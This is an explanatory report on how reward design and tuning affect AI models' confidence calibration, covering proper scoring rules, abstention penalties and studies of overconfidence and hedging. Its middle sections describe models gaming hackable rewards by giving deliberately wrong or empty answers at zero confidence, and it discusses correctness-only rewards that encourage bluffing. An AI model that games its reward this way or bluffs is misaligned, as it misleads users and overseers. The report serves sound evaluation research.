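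The square works because, as confidence rises, a further increase adds less to the reward for a right answer and subtracts more from the reward for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports c = 0.6, a slightly higher report raises the reward for a right answer at a rate of 0.8 per unit and lowers the reward for a wrong one at a rate of 1.2. Right answers are 1.5 times as common as wrong ones, so the two effects cancel. Under the linear rule, both rates are 1 at every level of confidence, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 1 if right answers are more common and 0 if wrong ones are.

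Tan and colleagues give the general condition as c · f′(c) = −(1 − c) · g′(c) for every c, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two rewards. Many pairs of functions satisfy it, and Shuford, Albert and Massengill had already derived their general form in 1966. One well-known pair is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 4.6 points instead of 0.98, and the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

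Models usually state whole percentages. Tan and colleagues prove that the best available report is then one of the two values on either side of p.

Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the probability that the grader will mark the answer right, which can differ from the probability that it is right. If a model is right 60% of the time, and the grader accepts all of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones, the grader marks it right 64% of the time. The model then gets the highest expected reward by reporting 64% confidence.

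### Penalties for wrong answers and the option to abstain

A grader can also give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than abstaining when p > L/(1 + L). With L = 1 the threshold is 50%, and a model with p = 0.6 gains 0.2 on average by answering. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and the same model would lose 0.6 on average, so it should abstain. A developer who wants a threshold of t can set L to t/(1 − t). Rewarding only correctness sets L to 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess.

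This rule doesn't require the model to state its confidence, but the reply reveals only whether p is above or below the threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to adapt to any threshold. They drew t at random for each training question and told the model both the threshold and the penalty. An ideal model would have answered fewer questions as t rose, but their small, four-billion-parameter model refused about as often at every threshold. It also refused too often at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as t increased.

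Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence instead, and counted the question as answered whenever c was at least t. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the threshold at t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward for a right answer is

c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt, from t = c to t = 1, which equals 2c − c²

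For a wrong answer, the same calculation gives −c². These are the rewards a model gets if the grader uses the Brier reward and adds 1 for a right answer. We can therefore think of this rule as a way to grade one report for many users, each with a different tolerance for error.

### When the grader also likes confidence

Graders may reward confidence itself, as well as how well it matches the outcome. The next two examples are illustrations created for this report, not published results.

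In the first, the grader adds a bonus of b per unit of confidence to a Brier term with weight k. The average reward is bc − k(c − p)² − kp(1 − p). Its slope, b − 2k(c − p), is zero at

c = p + b/(2k)

If this is above 1, the best report is 100%. With b = 0.4 and k = 1, a model with p = 0.6 maximizes its average reward by reporting 80%, which gets 0.04, compared with 0 for the truthful report of 60%.

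The truthful report is not the best one here because the penalty's slope does not cancel the benefit's at that point. The benefit rises by 0.4 per unit of reported confidence everywhere, but the Brier penalty is flat at the truthful report, c = p, so a small exaggeration always adds more benefit than penalty. Raising k to 4 lowers the best report to 65%, but no finite k lowers it to 60%.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study the general problem, which they credit to Boutilier. The sender is rewarded twice for one report, once for its accuracy and once for the decision it leads to. They point out that a bonus at a constant rate distorts reports without destroying information, as long as the best report stays below the maximum. In the example, a user who knew b and k could recover p by subtracting 20 points from any report below 100%. But every model with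 p of 80% or more would report 100%, so the user couldn't tell those models apart.

A bonus can also depend on whether the reported confidence reaches a threshold, as when a user acts only on confident answers. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the user can then compensate for exaggeration by raising the threshold. Suppose the user wants to accept answers with p of at least 60%, and acceptance adds a bonus of 0.04 to the model's Brier reward. The user should set the threshold at 80%. At p = 0.6, claiming 80% lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.2² = 0.04, which exactly cancels the bonus. At p = 0.7 the loss is only 0.01, so the model claims 80%, but at p = 0.5 it is 0.09, so the model reports 50%. The user accepts the intended answers even though some reports are inflated. To set the threshold, however, the user has to know the size of the bonus.

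In the second illustration, there is no Brier term. The grader gives a bonus of bc for every answer and deducts dc if the answer is wrong, so the average reward is

c[b − (1 − p)d]

The best report is 100% if p > 1 − b/d, which makes the bracket positive, and 0% otherwise. With b = 0.4 and d = 0.8, the threshold is 50%, so a model with p = 0.6 reports 100%. If d rises to 2, the threshold is 80% and the same model reports 0%. If d is smaller than b, every model reports 100% and the signal is useless. Even a well-chosen penalty of this kind produces a signal with only two levels, much like the option to abstain.

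A curved penalty makes the truthful report the best one across the full range of p. If the penalty for a wrong answer is b × ln(1/(1 − c)) instead of dc, its average slope at the honest report is −b for every p, which exactly cancels the bonus. With b = 1, this is a rule that Tan and colleagues tested as the Brier-log hybrid. A developer can use it to offset a preference for confidence only if they know how large that preference is.

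The table gives the average reward for four reports by a model with p = 0.6.

| Reward | Says 0% | Says 60% | Says 80% | Says 100% | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | any |
| +c if right, −c if wrong | 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Brier | −0.60 | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Brier plus bonus of 0.4c | −0.60 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 80% |
| Bonus of 0.4c, penalty of 0.8c if wrong | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 100% |
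| Bonus of 0.4c, penalty of 2c if wrong | 0 | −0.24 | −0.32 | −0.40 | 0% |
| Bonus of 0.4c, curved penalty if wrong | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | no lower limit | 60% |

### How a free signal acquires a differential cost

Producing a confident word takes no extra effort, so effort can't keep it honest. A penalty that depends on the outcome can, because models that are likely to be wrong incur it more often. Suppose a confident error loses one point. A confident answer then loses 0.4 points on average for a model with a 0.6 probability of being right, but only 0.05 points for a model with a 0.95 probability. Under the same rule, the weaker model's expected penalty is eight times as large, and honest signalling needs this difference.

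The researchers in the Budapest experiment had to know each sender's quality to charge the right price, but a grader doesn't need to know p. It only needs to check whether each answer was right, because over many questions with the same p, the share of right answers will be close to p. If nobody checks the answers, stated confidence is cheap talk again. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models AI confidence as a strategic signal, also treats cheap talk separately from proper scoring, in which a forecaster's score depends on outcomes.

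### Why scoring calibration alone fails

The proof that the Brier reward favours honesty treats p, the probability that the answer is correct, as fixed, but a model can change p by choosing a different answer. An honest report has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at p = 0.6 and reaches its maximum of zero at both p = 1 and p = 0. A model often can't be certain that its best answer is right, but it can almost always give an answer it knows is wrong. If it reports 0% confidence in that answer, it is perfectly calibrated and gets a perfect score.

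In the trade-off function, the level of an honest sender's costs didn't affect whether honesty was stable. Here the level matters because it determines which answer the model gives.

Adding a point for each right answer closes the loophole. The average reward becomes

E = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

For any answer, the best report is still c = p, and an honest report now earns p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, an honest attempt earns 0.36. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns zero.

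Damani and colleagues prove this for a whole class of scoring rules. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, S(c, 1) the loss for stating confidence c in a right answer, and S(c, 0) the loss for stating it in a wrong one. An honest model earns

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

When p rises, the honest report rises with it, but a proper rule is flat at the honest report, so this adjustment has no effect on the average reward to begin with. What remains is the direct effect of being right more often:

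W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

Better answers never receive a lower reward as long as the bracket is at most λ. For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so one point per right answer is enough.

For log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. With λ = 1, the guarantee fails in the running example. An honest attempt at p = 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns zero.

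Tan and colleagues extend the result to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer can vary with the stated confidence. They call a reward "hackable" if a model can gain by lowering its own chance of being right. A model can lower that chance to any degree by mixing real attempts with gibberish. If f and g are the rewards for right and wrong answers at a given confidence, a proper scoring rule avoids this problem when f(0) is at least as large as g(0). Checking zero confidence is enough because f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases. With a Brier term of weight k, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is zero, so the guarantee holds up to k = 1 and fails beyond it.

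In the next table, giving up means answering wrongly on purpose with 0% confidence, which earns zero under every rule.

| Reward | Honest attempt, p = 0.6 | Honest attempt, p = 0.4 | When giving up earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.40 | never |
| Brier alone | −0.24 | −0.24 | whenever the model is unsure |
| Log loss alone | −0.67 | −0.67 | whenever the model is unsure |
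| Correctness plus Brier | 0.36 | 0.16 | never |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 0.12 | −0.08 | p below 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log loss | −0.07 | −0.27 | p below about 0.65 |

Under correctness plus Brier, "I don't know" earns zero if the grader marks it as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so the reward never favours abstaining. A developer who wants the model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold t could reward abstentions with t², which is 0.25 for a threshold of 50%.

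### Do models find the loophole?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, with each of these rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two of reading questions. They left out a normalisation step from the training algorithm that earlier work had linked to overconfidence. With the Brier score or log loss alone, accuracy ended at or below 0.03% on every set.

Damani and colleagues got the same result with a Brier-only reward, although they started from a model already trained for accuracy. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero.

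The mixed rewards had less uniform effects. One of the reading sets, HotpotQA-Modified, supplies eight passages with each question. Easy questions include both of the passages needed for the answer, medium questions include one, and hard questions include neither. The table shows accuracy on this set and on the hardest third of each mathematics set.

| Reward | Reading, easy | Reading, medium | Reading, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
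|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

On the reading questions, the results closely match the theory. The correctness-plus-Brier reward preserved accuracy. Doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. Log loss, which makes giving up worthwhile over a wider range of p, reduced accuracy more. Models trained with hackable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

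The mathematics results are harder to explain. On DeepMath, the doubled Brier weight destroyed accuracy even on the easiest third, where a model trained for correctness alone got 53% right. On BigMath it did almost no harm, although accuracy on the hardest third was well below the 50% threshold. The theory shows when giving up earns more reward, but not whether training will find that strategy. Accuracy may also fail to show that a model has given up. If most of the hard BigMath problems are ones the model solves either nearly always or nearly never, it could give up on the second kind without losing many right answers. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation open.

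Damani and colleagues found a similar contrast when they combined correctness with log loss. In a toy task, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of zero. The model trained with log loss did so almost every time and scored zero accuracy, while a model trained with correctness plus Brier got 34% right. On reading questions much like those in the table, the model trained with the same log-loss reward did not fall back on invalid answers, and its accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. This model had seven billion parameters, more than twice as many as the one in the table, and they suspect that both model size and the mix of questions matter.

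Log loss can be safe if it has a small weight and there is a limit on how low stated confidence can go. Tan and colleagues treated the lowest possible report as about 0.5% in their experiments. With that limit and a weight of 0.19 on the log loss, the guarantee holds for every report the model can make. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

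All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they differ in how much they deduct for other reports. At p = 0.6, the Brier score deducts 0.04 for saying either 40% or 80%. The Brier-log hybrid deducts 0.08 for saying 80% and 0.04 for saying 40%, so it favours underconfidence. One of the rules that Tan and colleagues designed to favour overconfidence deducts 0.020 for saying 80% and 0.028 for saying 40%. A model that could estimate p exactly would be honest under all three, but one that can't loses less by erring low under the hybrid and high under Tan and colleagues' rule.

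They ranked eight rewards from most overconfident to most underconfident and compared mean confidence with accuracy after training. On BigMath, confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points with the correctness-only reward, by 18 with the most overconfident proper rule, and by 2 with correctness plus Brier. With one of the underconfident rules, confidence was 4 points below accuracy. The results did not follow the ranking perfectly, because the hybrid ranked most underconfident was almost exactly calibrated. Two other small models showed a similar trend, apart from one run in which many replies had formatting errors.

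Before reinforcement learning, the correctness-only model expressed an average confidence of 95% on BigMath, though only 25% of its answers were right. Training raised its accuracy to 67% but its average confidence only rose to 99%, as one would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on the stated confidence c.

Favoring caution may reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the model trained with the Brier-log hybrid got 33% of the easy problems and 29% of the hard ones right, compared with 53% and 42% for the correctness-only model. The hybrid isn't hackable, so giving up never earns more on average than an honest attempt, but the difference can be tiny. When a model has a 10% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.1 under the correctness-only reward, 0.01 under correctness plus Brier and 0.005 under the hybrid. A model that gains so little from attempting hard problems may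 be slower to learn to solve them.

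## What do calibration studies find before and after tuning?

Pretraining already uses a proper scoring rule, log loss, applied to words instead of answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the word that follows. Suppose one word follows a certain phrase 60% of the time and another follows it 40% of the time. A model that gives them 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.98.

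When log loss is used as a reward in reinforcement learning, a model can exploit it by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Pretraining prevents this because the text determines the correct next word. The model can reduce its loss only by predicting the text better, which includes matching its probabilities to the actual frequencies.

### Multiple-choice questions

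Researchers first tested calibration on multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models, which have only been through pretraining, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each model gave to each lettered option. On BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

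The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even with 20 examples in the prompt. To use "none of the above" well, a model has to judge whether any of the other options is right, not just compare them with each other.

### Probabilities and words

A base model's words can be a poor guide to its probabilities, and users see only the words. Kadavath and colleagues had models answer a question and then judge whether their answer was true or false. Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "true" was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%. With examples, it was reasonably calibrated. So the models had some information about how likely their answers were to be correct, but didn't report it reliably without examples.

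A base model probably learns what confidence percentages to state from its training text, just as it learns tone. Log loss rewards it for predicting the number a writer chose, regardless of how often the model's own answers are right.

Writers also have habits that have little to do with probability. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several kinds of text and found that "100" was especially common in newspaper articles, which often quote people expressing absolute certainty. "50" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They also found that hedges common in these texts tended to be common in commercial chatbots' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. The correlations for percentages were weaker, and Ulmer and colleagues couldn't check whether the developers had trained the chatbots on these texts.

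### Calibration over meanings

When a model answers an open-ended question, its probability is split between "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other way of saying the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

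Pretraining never scores the total probability a model gives to all wordings of an answer, but Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason this total could still be calibrated. Suppose that on some group of questions, a model gives its leading answer a total probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3 would lower the model's average loss by about 0.02 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

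Pretraining should find such improvements if they are easy to learn, which is a plausible but unproven assumption. A model writes one word at a time, so it has to start shifting probability at the first word. To do this, it must be able to predict how likely its answer is to mean "Paris" before writing any of it. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately, but gives no reason to expect it after tuning with rewards or when a model reasons step by step before answering.

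Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a full sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, unlike in the multiple-choice tests, perhaps because the lettered format itself is difficult for small models.

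They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small add-ons to predict, from a mathematics question alone, how a base model's answers would be distributed. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

### What tuning changes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after tuning. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the tuned model's did not. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI gave them.

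Reinforcement learning can have this effect because it rewards a model for giving its best answer every time. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives them 60% and 40% of the time is calibrated, but it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the more likely answer is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability of giving that answer towards 100%, although the answer still has only a 60% chance of being right.

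The damage may be partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined a model tuned on human preferences and found that it looked badly miscalibrated. They then raised its temperature setting to 2.5. Any value above 1 flattens the model's probabilities, and 2.5 turns a probability of 95% on a true-or-false question into 76%. This one setting largely fixed calibration on three tests, so tuning seems to have exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change couldn't repair.

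Later studies found similar changes in other models. According to *DiCal* (2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU, but its tuned versions are significantly overconfident. Many of the tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were also miscalibrated over meanings, usually toward overconfidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions and found that the base version was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording than the base version's did.

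#### Which stage is responsible?

Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. This stage still uses log loss, so according to Nakkiran and colleagues' theory it needn't harm calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

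An earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found instead that supervised fine-tuning on instructions significantly damaged calibration, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback added little further damage. The two results may be compatible. Log loss favours calibration on the kind of text a model is trained on, and test questions can differ from the fine-tuning examples. The 2023 study found more damage from synthetic examples that were poorly distributed. Its reinforcement learning also started from a model that was already miscalibrated, so there may have been less calibration left to lose.

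Fine-tuning on example replies can also teach a model to sound confident before reward training begins. Ulmer and colleagues looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in four public fine-tuning datasets. In three of them, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although many phrases were neutral or ambiguous.

The chat format also affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of data, format and reward, because developers change all three together and often don't publish the details. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train copies of one model on the same questions and vary only the reward, as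 Tan and colleagues did.

#### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning can also disturb calibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues predicted, but often by making models underconfident. This happened when base models reasoned before answering mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many sampled attempts reached a different one. If 30 of 50 attempts agree on the right answer, for example, the measured confidence is only 60%.

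Tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set. A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so the proposed mechanism for calibration fails. Poor calibration over meanings therefore doesn't always mean that training has rewarded bluffing.

### Hedges in current models

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the hedges that models use without being asked for their confidence. They tested five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the main subject removed. For instance, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

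The models answered 98% of the complete questions, and 39% of those answers were wrong. When the subject was missing, they asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. The models mentioned the missing information or said what they had assumed in only 27 of these 471 answers.

The published percentages imply the following counts for both forms of the questions together.

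| | Hedged | Not hedged | Share hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 128 | 390 | 24.7% |
| Right answers | 72 | 579 | 11.1% |
| Share wrong | 64.0% | 40.2% | |

Hedged answers were wrong considerably more often than unhedged ones, but about 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A user who ignored every hedged answer would reduce the error rate only from 44% to 40% and would lose 72 right answers. The AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance and well below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues reported for realistic factual questions.

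The models also didn't hedge much more when a question was incomplete and they had to guess what it was about. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Some features of the study may have made hedging look rarer or less informative than it is in ordinary use. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. They told the models to answer concisely and turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. They also included some unusually difficult questions, some from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, and 14 that referred to answer options the models couldn't see. The results fit Kalai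 and colleagues' account of guessing, but Sadi and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained.

A hedge could still be useful if a user learned what level of confidence it indicates in a particular model. Liu and Cohan measured how well that knowledge would carry over to new questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence and used the result to predict its internal confidence elsewhere. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. GPT-5's internal confidence when it used a given phrase tended to be higher on datasets where it was more accurate, so the same "probably" can indicate different levels of confidence on easy and hard questions.

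Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 on the same dataset and 0.12 on others. However, its phrases differed little in internal confidence, so even a user who read them all as meaning the same thing would have made small errors. Their order by confidence also changed a lot between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.32.

### Stated percentages

Tuning can worsen the calibration of one confidence measure while improving that of another. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and others in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made token probabilities less calibrated but made the percentages that models stated in words more calibrated. A finding that tuning harms calibration applies only to the measure used.

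Stated percentages can still be far too high. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between pairs of models from a group of ten that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each model made three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win, so calibrated estimates should average 50%, and researchers can test this without deciding who won.

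The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, when neither had seen the other's case, and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished with estimates above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is a little too strong, because neither model had seen its opponent's final speech, and two calibrated forecasters with different information could occasionally both be optimistic. But calibrated estimates couldn't average 83.3% over many debates.

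Much of the overconfidence depended on the prompt. When models debated identical copies of themselves, their average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also told them that this chance was exactly 50%, the average began at 50.0% and rose to only 57.1%, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%. For comparison, Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters gave themselves an average chance of 65%.

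Social setting has a similar influence. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. Some models used mainly percentages in one role and mainly hedges in another, and calibration varied drastically between roles. Across their tests of roles and subjects, calibration errors reached 44 percentage points. In some cases, models used confident phrases more often for wrong answers than for right ones. A calibration score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and changing the prompt might change how models rank.

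### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Abstention is easier to compare across models than wording. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. This is the abstention rule from the previous section with L = 1, so answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

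Scores have risen quickly. At launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A later version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page lists GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67.

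A model can score higher by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining when it would otherwise answer wrongly. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to abstaining more often instead of giving wrong answers, and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to greater accuracy. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. A model that answered every question and got 83.5% right would have the same score without signalling doubt.

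Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. For Fable 5.2, the model with the highest score, the rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it abstains.

The lowest hallucination rate on the revised test is 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. But a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell which questions it would get right. A model that refused every question would get 0%, and the lowest rate on the older test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. To find out whether models decline the questions they would get wrong, testers would have to make them answer the questions they declined and count the correct answers.

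## Why does rewarding only correct answers encourage bluffing?

A correctness-only reward directly encourages a model to answer, because "I don't know" gets no reward. The reward doesn't depend directly on how sure the model sounds, so if its expressed confidence rises during training, the rise is a side effect.

### From rare facts to guesses

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, where they relate a model's errors in writing statements to its errors in recognising true ones. Their recognition test is half true statements and half plausible errors picked at random. The model counts as judging a statement true if it gives that statement a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The model is fairly likely to write any false statement above this threshold. If the model is roughly calibrated and there are many more wrong answers than right ones, its error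 rate in writing is therefore at least about twice its error rate on the test. Birthdays meet the second condition, with 364 wrong dates for each right one.

Models do well on such a test when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can recognise only the ones it has seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it hasn't seen with a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Their minimum error rate for birthdays therefore depends on the share that appear only once in the training text. A calibrated model gives dates about as often as that text does, so when it doesn't know a birthday, it still gives a date, which is nearly always wrong. The result holds even if the text contains many people admitting that they don't know.

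Rare facts don't explain every error. Models also invent books and articles, although real publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be bad at storing this information.

Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but rewarding only correct answers favours guessing even when the answer is very unlikely to be right. A model that picked random dates for 10,000 unknown birthdays would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and would outscore a model that declined to answer.

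In reinforcement learning, the strength of this pressure depends on the question. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a question, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If one guess is right, that guess becomes more probable and "I don't know" becomes less probable. If every guess is wrong, all eight replies score zero and the update changes nothing. The reward therefore directly discourages abstention only on questions where guessing sometimes works. If a model also stops abstaining on questions where its guesses are always wrong, that behavior must have generalized from questions where they are sometimes right.

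### Benchmarks as a second round of selection

Most of the benchmarks developers use to choose between finished models also favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones in June 2025, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Its suggested scores are 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a false answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know".

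On SimpleQA, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini differed much less in accuracy than in error rate. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the other 63.2%.

Accuracy can also mislead a developer who is considering a method for reducing errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four leading models of the time. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The percentages below are derived from the published SimpleQA scores.

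| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

In three of the four models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

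This shows which models an accuracy benchmark favours, but not how much developers rely on such benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model was less accurate on SimpleQA, so accuracy on one test isn't decisive. Some newer benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, also deduct points for errors. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argued that adding more hallucination tests wouldn't be enough, and that the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards had to change.

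### Stating the penalty in the question

If a benchmark deducts points for errors but its prompts don't mention the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to the scoring rule. It has to be equally cautious on every test, so it will lose points either on tests that penalize errors or on tests that don't. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in each question. For instance, the prompt can state that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. With the rule stated, a model can guess when errors aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is large, so learning to abstain no longer lowers its accuracy score.

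When the prompt told GPT-5-mini always to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Its extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without the instruction. The 9% figure assumes that the instruction didn't change the answers it would have given anyway, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

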